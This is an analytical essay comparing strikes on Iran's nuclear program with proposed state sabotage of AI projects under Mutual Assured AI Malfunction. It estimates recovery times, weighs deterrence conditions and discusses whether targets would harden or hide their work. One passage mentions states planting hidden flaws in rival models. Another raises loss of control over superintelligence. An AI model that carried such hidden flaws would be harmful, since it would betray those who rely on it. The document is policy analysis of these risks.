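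Ali Khamenei had ruled for more than 36 years, so Iran would have needed a successor before long. A successor chosen in peacetime might have been more cautious. Fortune's *U.S. intel assessment Iran regime change was unlikely* (2026) describes the selection of Khamenei's son as a sign of resistance. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima describes a more militarized Iran in which the Guards have an even larger role.

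The failure of diplomacy explains much of what happened before 2025. Iran expanded its enrichment capacity without having been bombed. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran developed, tested and deployed more than 1,000 advanced centrifuges, according to Carnegie Endowment (2021). Since 2025, the effects of attacks and failed diplomacy have become harder to separate. Washington and Tehran were in talks when the second war began, and fighting resumed in July 2026, weeks after they signed the memorandum. The nuclear policy expert Ariel Levite wrote that month that the agreement was dead "for all intents and purposes".

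### Whether repeated strikes can hold the program down

One answer to Iran's secrecy is to attack again whenever it starts to rebuild. How well this works depends partly on whether later attacks do as much damage as the first. Suppose the first round adds six months to the time Iran needs to build a bomb, and Iran does not work any faster in response.

| Rounds of strikes | Total delay if every round adds six months | Total delay if each round adds half as much as the last |
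|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 11.3 months |

If every round of strikes delays the program by six months, an attack every six months could hold it in place indefinitely. But if the first round adds six months and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total delay never reaches a year.

The second war added no measurable delay, but it was a poor test of whether strikes delay a nuclear program because nuclear sites were not the main American target. Supporters of repeated strikes can reasonably argue that the threat of more strikes has been enough to keep Iran from rebuilding. The long pause in known enrichment fits that argument but doesn't prove it.

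Iran is moving equipment to places where another round of strikes would achieve less. Trump has repeatedly threatened to hit Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). If American bombs cannot reach its deepest halls, aircraft could still damage the entrances, but Iran could dig them out again. Destroying the equipment inside might require troops. Ynet reports that Iran has moved ground forces to protect a fortified nuclear site from a possible Israeli commando raid, so it seems to expect a ground attack.

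The attackers would also need to know where to strike. Israeli intelligence reportedly followed the centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain even though no inspectors were on the ground. It would have to do the same for every important shipment, and a small workshop would be harder to find than a mountain complex that satellites can photograph.

In November 2026 the United States had two aircraft carriers and tens of thousands of personnel in the region and could have launched a new offensive within two to four days of an order, according to CBS News. Israel depends heavily on American help. According to International Business Times' *Netanyahu Reportedly Sought to Resume Strikes Against Iran This Week* (2026), Prime Minister Netanyahu said Israel would strike alone but asked Washington to help with defenses, and he met resistance. The Times of Israel reported in *Trump says he doesn't support an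 Israeli strike on Iran* that Trump said on 30 November that Israel should not attack before it had a new government.

By 4 December Trump was saying that Israeli strikes would "make sense" once that government was in place, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. He will be weaker politically from January, when his party loses control of both houses of Congress and his opponents gain more say over funding an unpopular war. A policy of striking whenever Iran rebuilds needs the support of successive elected governments in the United States and Israel for as long as Iran keeps its knowledge and uranium.

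US officials have also argued that they can contain Iran without more bombing. On 13 November Secretary of State Rubio said there was no need for military action because the blockade of Iranian ports was causing so much economic pain. The US military says the blockade had stopped more than $30 billion in oil exports by 11 November. A loss on that scale could slow the rebuilding of large plants, but it would do less to stop a small plant from enriching the existing stock to weapons grade. Iran was still fencing off Behjatabad in November despite the blockade.

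Neither the bombing nor the blockade has brought an agreement on inspections closer. In July the United States bombed Iran for 13 nights in a row, and US analysts judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). Iran refuses to discuss its nuclear program until Washington lifts the blockade and meets six other conditions.

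The threat of more strikes may be keeping Iran from openly rebuilding, but it is also Iran's stated reason for excluding the inspectors who could detect a secret program. Withdrawing the threat might get the inspectors back in, but it could also remove a restraint on rebuilding.

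## How much time sabotage could cost an AI project

The 2025 strikes destroyed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity but apparently left much of its enriched uranium, which helps explain why the delay was short. The delay to an AI project would likewise depend on whether the attack reached the part that takes longest to replace. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged an AI project to delay it, so estimates have to start from the parts of such a project.

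### The MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the AI data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a state trying to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. That state could use the system to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it finishes, and a government that expects this may decide not to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major AI powers are already in this position, whether or not those powers have recognized it.

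They expect states to respond first by spying and covertly interfering with a model's training. A state that found these too weak could escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

They argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt, partly because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not stop hackers or disloyal employees. Training is also unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so developers may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault.

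These are good reasons to expect an attack to do damage, but how long the damage lasts depends on how quickly the developer can replace each thing it has lost.

### Chips, buildings and power

The best public figures on data centers come from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. As of November 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

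Epoch AI tracks 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts, and the largest, New Carlisle, has about 7% of that. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covers roughly 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. If the untracked sites use power about as efficiently as the tracked ones, New Carlisle has perhaps 3% of the world's capacity.

A developer that lost a site could replace it in several ways. The table uses lead times from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The middle column gives the total compute spending at which a developer has to resort to each method.

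| Way of getting compute | Scale of spending | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about six months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | one to two years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | two to three years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | two years |
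| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | four to five years |

Epoch AI made these estimates when the largest site drew about 300 megawatts, and construction can go faster. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI's more recent *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If an attack left the building and its power supply intact, recovery could be quicker still. Epoch AI estimates about 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network.

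The developer might not have to wait for any construction. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A government that considered the project vital could pay other companies to give up their chips, or order them to. The project could also move chips from serving customers to research. Both should be faster than building, though not instant, since the quick rentals in the table involve at most a few thousand chips. Replacing lost chips this way may become harder, because the same article forecasts that the leading developers will use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years.

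Developers also spread their work over several sites. Epoch AI's data lists Anthropic as a user of six sites, two of which it shares with other companies. New Carlisle, Anthropic's largest site, has a little under half of the compute at the four it doesn't share. Losing New Carlisle would therefore leave Anthropic with more than half its compute, and probably well over half, since it also rents from Google.

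A Chinese project that lost chips to sabotage would have much less computing power to replace them than an American one. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Sabotage might therefore delay China more than the United States, at least if it damages chips, even though MAIM treats the threat as mutual.

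### The data centers that Iran hit in 2026

Iran attacked commercial data centers in the first days of the 2026 war, which gives some evidence of how long repairs take. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Amazon confirmed that drones directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged a site in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. In April, the loss of a second site took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline.

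The damage lasted much longer than Amazon's early statements had suggested. By September, Amazon had restored only five services in each country, while more than 130 in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain remained disrupted, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Bahrain and parts of the Emirates were still offline in late October, almost eight months after the first strikes. Amazon has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the full repair time is still unknown.

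Most of Amazon's customers recovered sooner by moving their work to other regions. But in September Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

These were ordinary cloud-computing sites, much smaller than the largest AI data centers, and Amazon was trying to repair them in a war zone. Amazon could also serve customers from elsewhere, which may have made the repairs less urgent. A government in a race for superintelligence would presumably rebuild faster. But an AI developer might find it harder to move than Amazon's customers did, because training a leading model needs a very large number of chips that work together, while banking apps can run on spare servers in almost any region.

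### Why model weights are not like uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium because both are scarce physical inputs that governments can track and withhold. The comparison is useful for export controls but misleading for sabotage, because chips produce a model's weights much as centrifuges produce enriched uranium.

| Part of an AI project | Nearest nuclear counterpart | How the owner can replace it |
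|---|---|---|
| Chips, buildings and power | centrifuges or a reactor | borrow other chips within months, or rebuild in one to three years |
| Model weights | enriched uranium or plutonium | restore a copy, or train the model again |
| Training data | natural uranium | restore a copy, or collect it again |
| Research know-how | knowledge of weapon design | recover it from staff, code and publications |
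| Staff | scientists and engineers | hire from other developers, or train people over years |

A trained model, like Iran's enriched uranium, stores work already done, in this case months of computing. But unlike uranium, the model's weights can be copied, and a developer can keep identical copies in several countries. Destroying one copy would then cause almost no delay.

The same is true during training, because developers regularly save the unfinished model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, raises this objection to the proposal in *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI argues that developers watch a model's performance so closely that they would probably notice interference before training ended, and could then go back to the last good version, losing only the work done since. If they took six weeks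 to notice, the delay would be about six weeks plus the time spent finding the cause.

Damage that nobody notices would delay a project longer, because the developer might build later work on a faulty model. Training data is also vulnerable to unnoticed damage. Copies protect it against fire, but not against errors that someone introduced before the copies were made. Developers also can't restore data without a copy, and some of Amazon's customers found that they had none.

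Know-how is harder to destroy in AI than it was in Iran, where few people had direct experience of designing a warhead. Several companies can train leading models and others are close behind, so many people must know most of what is needed. Losing a few researchers with rare skills could still slow a project, though there is even less evidence about this for AI than for Iran. As AI systems take over more of the research, some of the know-how will be in the models' weights, which the developer can copy.

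Shortages of chips and electric power are most likely to delay an AI project's recovery from sabotage. But an attack on chips or power supplies leaves the existing models intact, and a project with a capable model and half its chips can keep working.

### Losing half the compute for six months

Suppose an attack takes away half of a project's compute for six months, after which everything returns. The loss then depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. If T is the length of the outage in months and s is the share of compute that survives, the loss is

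T × (1 − s^a)

where a is 1 if progress is proportional to compute and 0.5 if it goes with the square root. With half the compute gone for six months, proportional progress gives a loss of 6 × (1 − 0.5) = 3 months. The square root of 0.5 is about 0.71, so the other assumption gives 6 × 0.29, or about 1.8 months.

Both values of a are assumed. A value below 1 seems reasonable, because researchers' ideas also matter and a team short of chips would drop its least useful experiments first. The example also assumes that the project borrows no chips and that its staff keep working at the same pace. The table covers outages of different sizes and lengths.

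| Compute lost | Length of outage | Loss if proportional | Loss if square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 6 months | 1.5 months | 0.8 months |
| Half | 6 months | 3 months | 1.8 months |
| Nine-tenths | 6 months | 5.4 months | 4.1 months |
| Half | 24 months | 12 months | 7 months |

A fast-growing company could plausibly regain its old level of compute in six months. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company adds half its starting stock in a little over six months, so deliveries it had already planned would replace what it lost, though it would still have less compute than without the attack. If the attack also disrupted those deliveries, the two-year row would be a better estimate.

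The formula assumes that a project can do some useful work with whatever compute it has left. That may not be true if its next step is a single training run too large for the surviving chips, and the project could then lose the whole six months. The formula could also overestimate the delay. If half the compute had been serving customers, the developer could cut them off and lose almost no research time.

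In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. By that measure, a leading developer that lost three months to sabotage would still be about a month ahead of the best open models, and one that lost 1.8 months would be about two months ahead.

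The comparison is rough because it uses released models, and a leading developer may have better unreleased ones. It also doesn't measure the gap between two governments' projects. But it suggests that removing half of a leading project's compute for six months, which would be a major act of sabotage, might delay the project by less than its current lead over models that anyone can download.

### The conditions in "Refining MAIM"

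MIRI agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence, but doubts that the threat of sabotage would stop the rival. Interdiction can prevent smarter-than-human AI only if outsiders can detect and interrupt some level of progress, and if the interruption stops the next step. MIRI's essay lists seven conditions for deterrence, which relies on a "red line" that triggers the attack. The judgments in the right-hand column below are about late 2026 and are not MIRI's.

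| Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| A state can't build the dangerous AI without crossing the red line | Not for the lines proposed so far |
| Rivals can monitor the line | For large buildings, but much less for the research inside them |
| Rivals can communicate it clearly | Possible for data centers, difficult for AI capabilities |
| The attacker is able to carry out the threat | It can do damage, but probably can't stop the project |
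| The attacker is willing to | Unproven between nuclear-armed states |
| The cost outweighs what the project would gain | Doubtful if the only cost is a delay |
| The threatened state responds to costs and benefits | Probably, though fear could make it take more risks |

Hendrycks has suggested one possible red line, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this to take months to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice and disrupt it. MIRI replies that it might go too fast for that, and that a red line so close to superintelligence leaves little room for error. Developers also hand over research to AI gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross the line. Sullivan worried about the same difficulty with nuclear programs, but IAEA inspectors can at least measure how far a state has enriched its uranium.

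Hardware is easier to monitor than what a model can do. The largest AI data centers give off so much heat that most need rows of cooling units outside the building, which satellites can photograph. Epoch AI can often tell from these images when a site starts operating, but not what its owner is using it for. Developers themselves struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training, so a foreign government would be guessing at its abilities.

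Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers show that drones can put commercial data centers out of service for many months, and that a government will attack such sites during a war. But Iran was already under heavy bombardment, and the countries it hit had no nuclear weapons. The strikes are therefore little evidence of whether China would bomb a data center in Texas, or the United States one in Inner Mongolia, in peacetime.

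MIRI considers the attacker's limited ability to stop an AI project a serious weakness of sabotage. Stuxnet damaged only a fraction of Iran's centrifuges, and MIRI expects sabotage of AI hardware to meet similar limits because developers use different kinds of chips in different places and could switch them off once they noticed an attack. MIRI also cites war games in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The sample is small, as MIRI acknowledges, and the results mostly reflect what players and organizers believed sabotage could do.

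If sabotage only delays a project, threatening it may not deter a government that thinks success would bring lasting dominance. Attackers could threaten a wider punishment, including strikes on targets unrelated to AI, but that threat would be more dangerous to carry out and perhaps harder to believe. MIRI acknowledges that risk-averse leaders might still give up a project with a high chance of failing.

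MIRI would prefer red lines much earlier in the process, such as at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centers. This fits the lead times above, since chip factories take longer to replace than anything else in the supply chain, and it would make monitoring easier. But stopping production would leave installed chips in place, and an early line would stop much ordinary AI work along with the dangerous kind, which MIRI accepts but most governments would not.

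### What a few months are worth

A three-month delay can decide a close race. If the leading project is two months ahead of its rival and loses three, the rival takes the lead by a month. If it was a year ahead, it is still nine months ahead and the rival has gained little. A state therefore has the most to gain from sabotage when it is already close behind.

The effect of a delay also depends on when it happens. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a period in which AI systems do all the work of AI research, and they suppose that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that pace, a project that began this period three months before its rival would have made 30 months of progress, at the old pace, by the time the rival started. A short delay just before this period could therefore prevent a very large gap. The same delay two years earlier might have had no lasting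 effect, because the developer would have had time to catch up.

An attacker that is not in the race, or wants nobody to win it, benefits from a delay only if someone uses the time. The attacker could negotiate limits and inspections or prepare its defenses, and researchers could find better ways to control the system. Otherwise, the developer builds the same system three months later, and the attacker has probably revealed a method that will not work again.

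Three months is too short a time to rely on an unforeseen event ending the AI project, the approach Eisenstadt suggests for nuclear programs. At the 5% yearly chance used earlier for Iraq, the chance of such an event in that time is only about 1.3%.

Continuous sabotage would delay a project more than a single attack would. A project that worked 20% more slowly for two years would lose almost five months. But if two rivals slowed each other equally, neither would get ahead, and unsabotaged developers would gain on them. Open-weight developers who started four months behind could overtake both rivals within two years.

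## Whether a sabotaged AI project would turn to secrecy and try harder

Losing half its compute for six months might delay an AI project by two or three months if its owners carried on as before. But they might hide the project, or put far more money and people into it. Since no state is known to have sabotaged a rival's leading AI project, nobody knows how the owners would react. The evidence is arguments, some game-theory models, an invented scenario, and comparisons with events that only partly resemble sabotage.

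### How an attack could backfire

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe how the United States could refuse to give in to threats of sabotage. It could promise massive retaliation, harden its AI projects, and make it hard for a rival to tell how advanced they were or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting mutual sabotage without agreed limits.

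In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND reviews how a government could defend a project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people). It could intercept attacks, conceal or reinforce sites, and spread the work out so that no single loss would stop it. Most of these measures cost money before any attack happens, and tighter security and duplicate facilities slow the work. The measures may also achieve little if some weak points remain exposed. A government that thinks an attack unlikely therefore has good reasons to put them off, but it would have fewer after an attack.

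An attack could also lead a government to take over a project that private companies now run. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), expects the US government to take a more active role if China sabotages American AI. A US government commission on China already recommended in 2024 that the country start a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). An attack would strengthen the case for spending on that scale.

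Critics also expect that a more intense race would make developers less careful. In the same collection as Mueller's essay, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, writes that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. Secrecy could make this worse, since outside researchers can't test a model they don't know about.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of how AI might develop, the leak of a leading model's weights to a foreign power starts a similar reaction, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes as a sprint to copy and scale up the system. But the sprint follows a leak, not sabotage, and the scenario shows only what its writers found plausible.

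Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. If one successful cyberattack led a country to close the gaps in its defenses, the next attack would have to be more violent and could risk nuclear war.

This assumes that the victim knows someone attacked it. Mueller notes that attacks small or subtle enough to conceal may also have limited effects. They could still slow a project by making its staff doubt their own work, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or just claim that it had, so that the United States would not trust them for sensitive military work. It is harder for leaders to rally the public around this kind of sabotage than around a burning data center.

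### Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to the critics

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). The table lists their main points, with a judgment on each.

| Objection | Reply | Does the reply answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| China and the US are only months apart, so neither will dominate | Fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one | Yes, if research speeds up that much |
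| Governments may not see the danger in time | Spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks is already routine | Partly, since an agency can collect facts and misjudge them |
| Victims may not know who attacked them | The threat works by stopping the project, so the attacker can stay anonymous | Yes |
| There is no clear red line | Vague threats can deter, and early attacks show where the line is | Partly, since a victim may misread the message |
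| Sabotage could start a war | A race to superintelligence creates that danger anyway | Only if the race would happen without the threats |
| The target may carry on regardless | It would have to spend heavily on protection, which slows research | Partly |
| The target may harden and hide its project | That would confirm its hostile intentions | No |

MIRI objects that the target may carry on regardless, as does *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND argument that a country loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or a rival wrecks it. The country may therefore continue and hope the attack fails.

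Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can aim their threats at the riskiest methods, above all fully automated AI research. The target could then continue its program with safer methods and lose much less than if it stopped. But they also say that most leading AI companies plan to automate their research. If the companies expect most of their future progress to come from automation, they could lose nearly as much by giving it up as by ending the program.

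Their answer on hardening is weaker. They argue that if a rival hardens its project and refuses transparency and negotiation, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence and could justifiably consider further steps. But a government that fears an attack would behave much like one planning to dominate its rivals. Iran's tunnels raise the same problem, since Iran says it dug them because of American and Israeli threats.

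Mueller, by contrast, thinks most measures to protect AI projects give a country little new offensive power and so need not alarm its rivals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. American strategists thus recommend some of this protection before any attack has happened. If the United States follows their advice, its rivals will have to judge whether it is preparing to survive sabotage or to race.

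Hendrycks and Khoja focus mainly on threats that persuade a rival to hold back, but they expect that states may need to carry out some early, limited attacks to show what they will not accept. They do not estimate how an attack would change the pace of the target's work. This matters because each warning attack could give the target a reason to protect itself against the next one, and some time to do it.

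### Whether a large AI project can hide

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest data centers are hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a very large site that normally takes two years to build would take six to ten if buried. A government that expected the AI race to end within a few years could not save its project by building underground after an attack.

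Moving the work into existing data centers would be much faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that AI is developed inside commercial clouds, where outsiders find it extremely hard to monitor. If the data centers missing from Epoch AI's database use power about as efficiently as the listed ones, they together draw about 18 gigawatts. A secret project hidden among them would need only about 6% of that power, even if it were as large as the biggest known site, which uses about one gigawatt.

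Intelligence agencies presumably know of many sites that Epoch AI doesn't list. But to sabotage a dispersed project, they would also have to find out which buildings it was using. Suppose that a project uses 20 of 200 similar data centers, and a rival that can't tell them apart disables 20 at random. On average, two of those would be the project's, so it would lose a tenth of its compute. Even if progress is proportional to compute, losing a tenth for six months delays the project by only about two and a half weeks. The other 18 sites would belong to bystanders, who would then have a grievance against the rival too.

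Dispersal also slows the project, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, which takes longer when they are far apart. Wildeford and Delaney think advances in distributed computing may allow a project to develop AGI in relative secrecy, but they do not estimate how much speed it would lose. In a comment under their essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that states might agree to keep their compute in large, visible sites even if technology made that unnecessary. A state that had just lost one of those sites to sabotage would be unlikely to sign such an agreement.

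It is easier to track a country's chip purchases than how it uses the chips. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines US officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. The officials might then sabotage a harmless project. If a country makes its own chips, foreign governments don't have export records to examine.

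Arnold also thinks that counting chips can lead observers to underestimate a rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. Its developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek was not hiding R1, but a government that wanted to hide its progress could take advantage of the same mistake.

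An AI project becomes easier to hide as the compute it needs falls. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Work that takes 1,000 megawatts today would take about 110 in two years and 37 in three. But rivals with large data centers could use the same methods on all their chips, so the hidden project would be repeating what they had done years earlier. A project small enough to hide would therefore be a poor way to stay ahead in a race, though it would work better for a government that only wanted to reach a fixed level of ability, however late.

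Human sources are probably the best way to learn what a data center is doing. Arnold describes security at American laboratories as very lax, and Delaney doubts that the United States could keep China from following its technical progress. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate, but notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models. Either government could cut off much of this information by restricting publication and screening staff, and could do so faster than it could move a single large data center.

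Secrecy about the research therefore seems the most likely response to sabotage, similar to Iran's exclusion of inspectors after the 2025 strikes. Foreign governments could still see the large buildings by satellite, but they would know less about the models inside. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a stable system of sabotage threats requires each side to be able to see and disrupt the other's work. An attack that led to such secrecy would weaken the system it was meant to enforce.

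### China under chip export controls

The closest real case to a sabotaged AI project is China's AI industry, which has faced US restrictions on sales of the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. Hendrycks and Khoja list the supply chain for the best AI hardware among a project's weak points, and say powerful states could block it for months or years.

China remains far behind the United States in computing power. The export controls probably explain part of this gap, but nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without them. American companies have also been spending heavily on chips.

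China's AI models were closer to the American ones than one would expect from its share of compute. In the spring of 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind. DeepSeek's compute-saving methods may help explain why, and a shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to look for such methods. Delaney suggests that China may also explore new model designs that need less compute. But every developer would like to save compute, so DeepSeek's R1 model does not prove that the chip export controls made Chinese researchers more inventive than they would otherwise have been.

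Chinese companies, including Huawei, also make AI chips, but these have not ended the shortage. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defense think tank, still listed the hardware to run advanced models among the areas where China was behind in 2025.

The controls did not create China's ambition to lead in AI. Arnold notes that Beijing had issued national plans in 2015 and 2017, several years earlier. The controls may have redirected that ambition toward domestic chips and cheaper methods, much as the Osirak raid redirected Iraq from a reactor to enrichment. They also did not make leading Chinese companies keep their models secret, since many now publish them. Losing access to foreign technology is evidently not enough to make a whole AI industry secretive.

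Sabotage would probably produce more secrecy than export controls do. A country that can't buy chips needs another supplier and may hide its purchases, but it has little reason to hide its data centers. It would have a reason if it lost one to an attack and feared another. Export controls are also public and reversible, and they kill nobody, so leaders can respond with industrial policy and trade talks instead of treating them as an act of war.

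Export controls also affect the timetable differently from sabotage. They destroy no completed work, so D in the break-even formula is zero, and they delay a project only if the shortage slows it more than the extra effort speeds it up. Sabotage causes an immediate loss that the target must make up. China's experience is therefore some evidence of how well a country can replace missing supplies, but poor evidence of how it would respond to an attack.

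### Whether the target has effort to spare

A government can respond to sabotage by trying harder only if it was holding back before. In 1981 Saddam wanted a bomb but had no organized program to build one, and the effort grew enormously after the raid. Iran's leaders had also not ordered a weapon before June 2025, but outsiders have seen no rush to build one since. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor at all. Whether a government that was holding back tries harder after an attack therefore depends on other factors too.

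Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and urge the United States not to provoke it. Mueller suggests that Beijing may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, and then to copy their work through espionage and put it to better use. If so, China could try much harder than it does now. Its leaders would also infer from an American attack on their data centers that Washington thought superintelligence was close and worth the risk of war. They could then start racing to build it, which the sabotage was meant to prevent.

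NIPP takes the opposite view, that China knows it is behind and gains from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. If China is already doing its best, an attack can't make it try much harder. Both views could be partly right. China may be working as hard as it can to catch up in chips and commercial models without having made superintelligence a national goal. An attack would then leave the industrial effort much as it was, but could prompt the state to gather chips and researchers into one project.

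People in the United States already talk about AI as a race. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes this view for raising the risk of conflict with China. But American companies still compete with one another and split the country's chips, so a government that pooled several companies' chips could give one project far more chips than it has now.

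Suppose sabotage destroys three months of work. To finish on its original date, the project would need more compute from the day of the attack onward than it would have had without the attack. The table uses the break-even formula to show how much more.

| Time left before the attack | Pace needed (k) | Extra compute if progress is proportional | Extra compute if progress follows the square root |
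|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.08 | 8% | 17% |
| 1 year | 1.25 | 25% | 56% |
| 3 months | 2 | 100% | 300% |

With a year or more left, the United States could probably find this much compute by taking chips from other companies. China could also pool its chips, but it has far fewer. The transfer would take time in either country, and with three months left there would hardly be time to organize it. A government takeover could also slow the work by driving away staff or delaying them with security checks.

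Early sabotage of an AI project is therefore easier to recover from than late sabotage. Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis about nuclear programs suggests the opposite, because a state that loses its only reactor early may give up. But an AI developer that loses a data center early still has its models, its staff and other chips it can rent.

An attacked government might also bargain. Delaney thinks the American public would care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China might offer to limit its own AI work in return. If China raced ahead while sabotaging American projects, he would expect Washington to escalate instead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents game-theory models in which shared dangers, such as losing control of the technology, could also create conditions for cooperation.

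Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China comes to expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If that happens, he estimates a 60% chance that China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Together, these imply about a 25% chance of the whole sequence. His last estimate also implies a 40% chance that the United States would refuse to back down even after losing six months. These are one researcher's guesses, and he acknowledges that the probabilities depend on one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

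The country most likely to be attacked may be one trying to catch up with the leader. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war over AGI unlikely, but relatively more likely when a state already has AGI and wants to remain the only one. The rival it attacked would have seen that AGI was possible and would probably already be working as fast as it could. An attack could add little to that rival's determination, but would give it a strong reason to hide its work.
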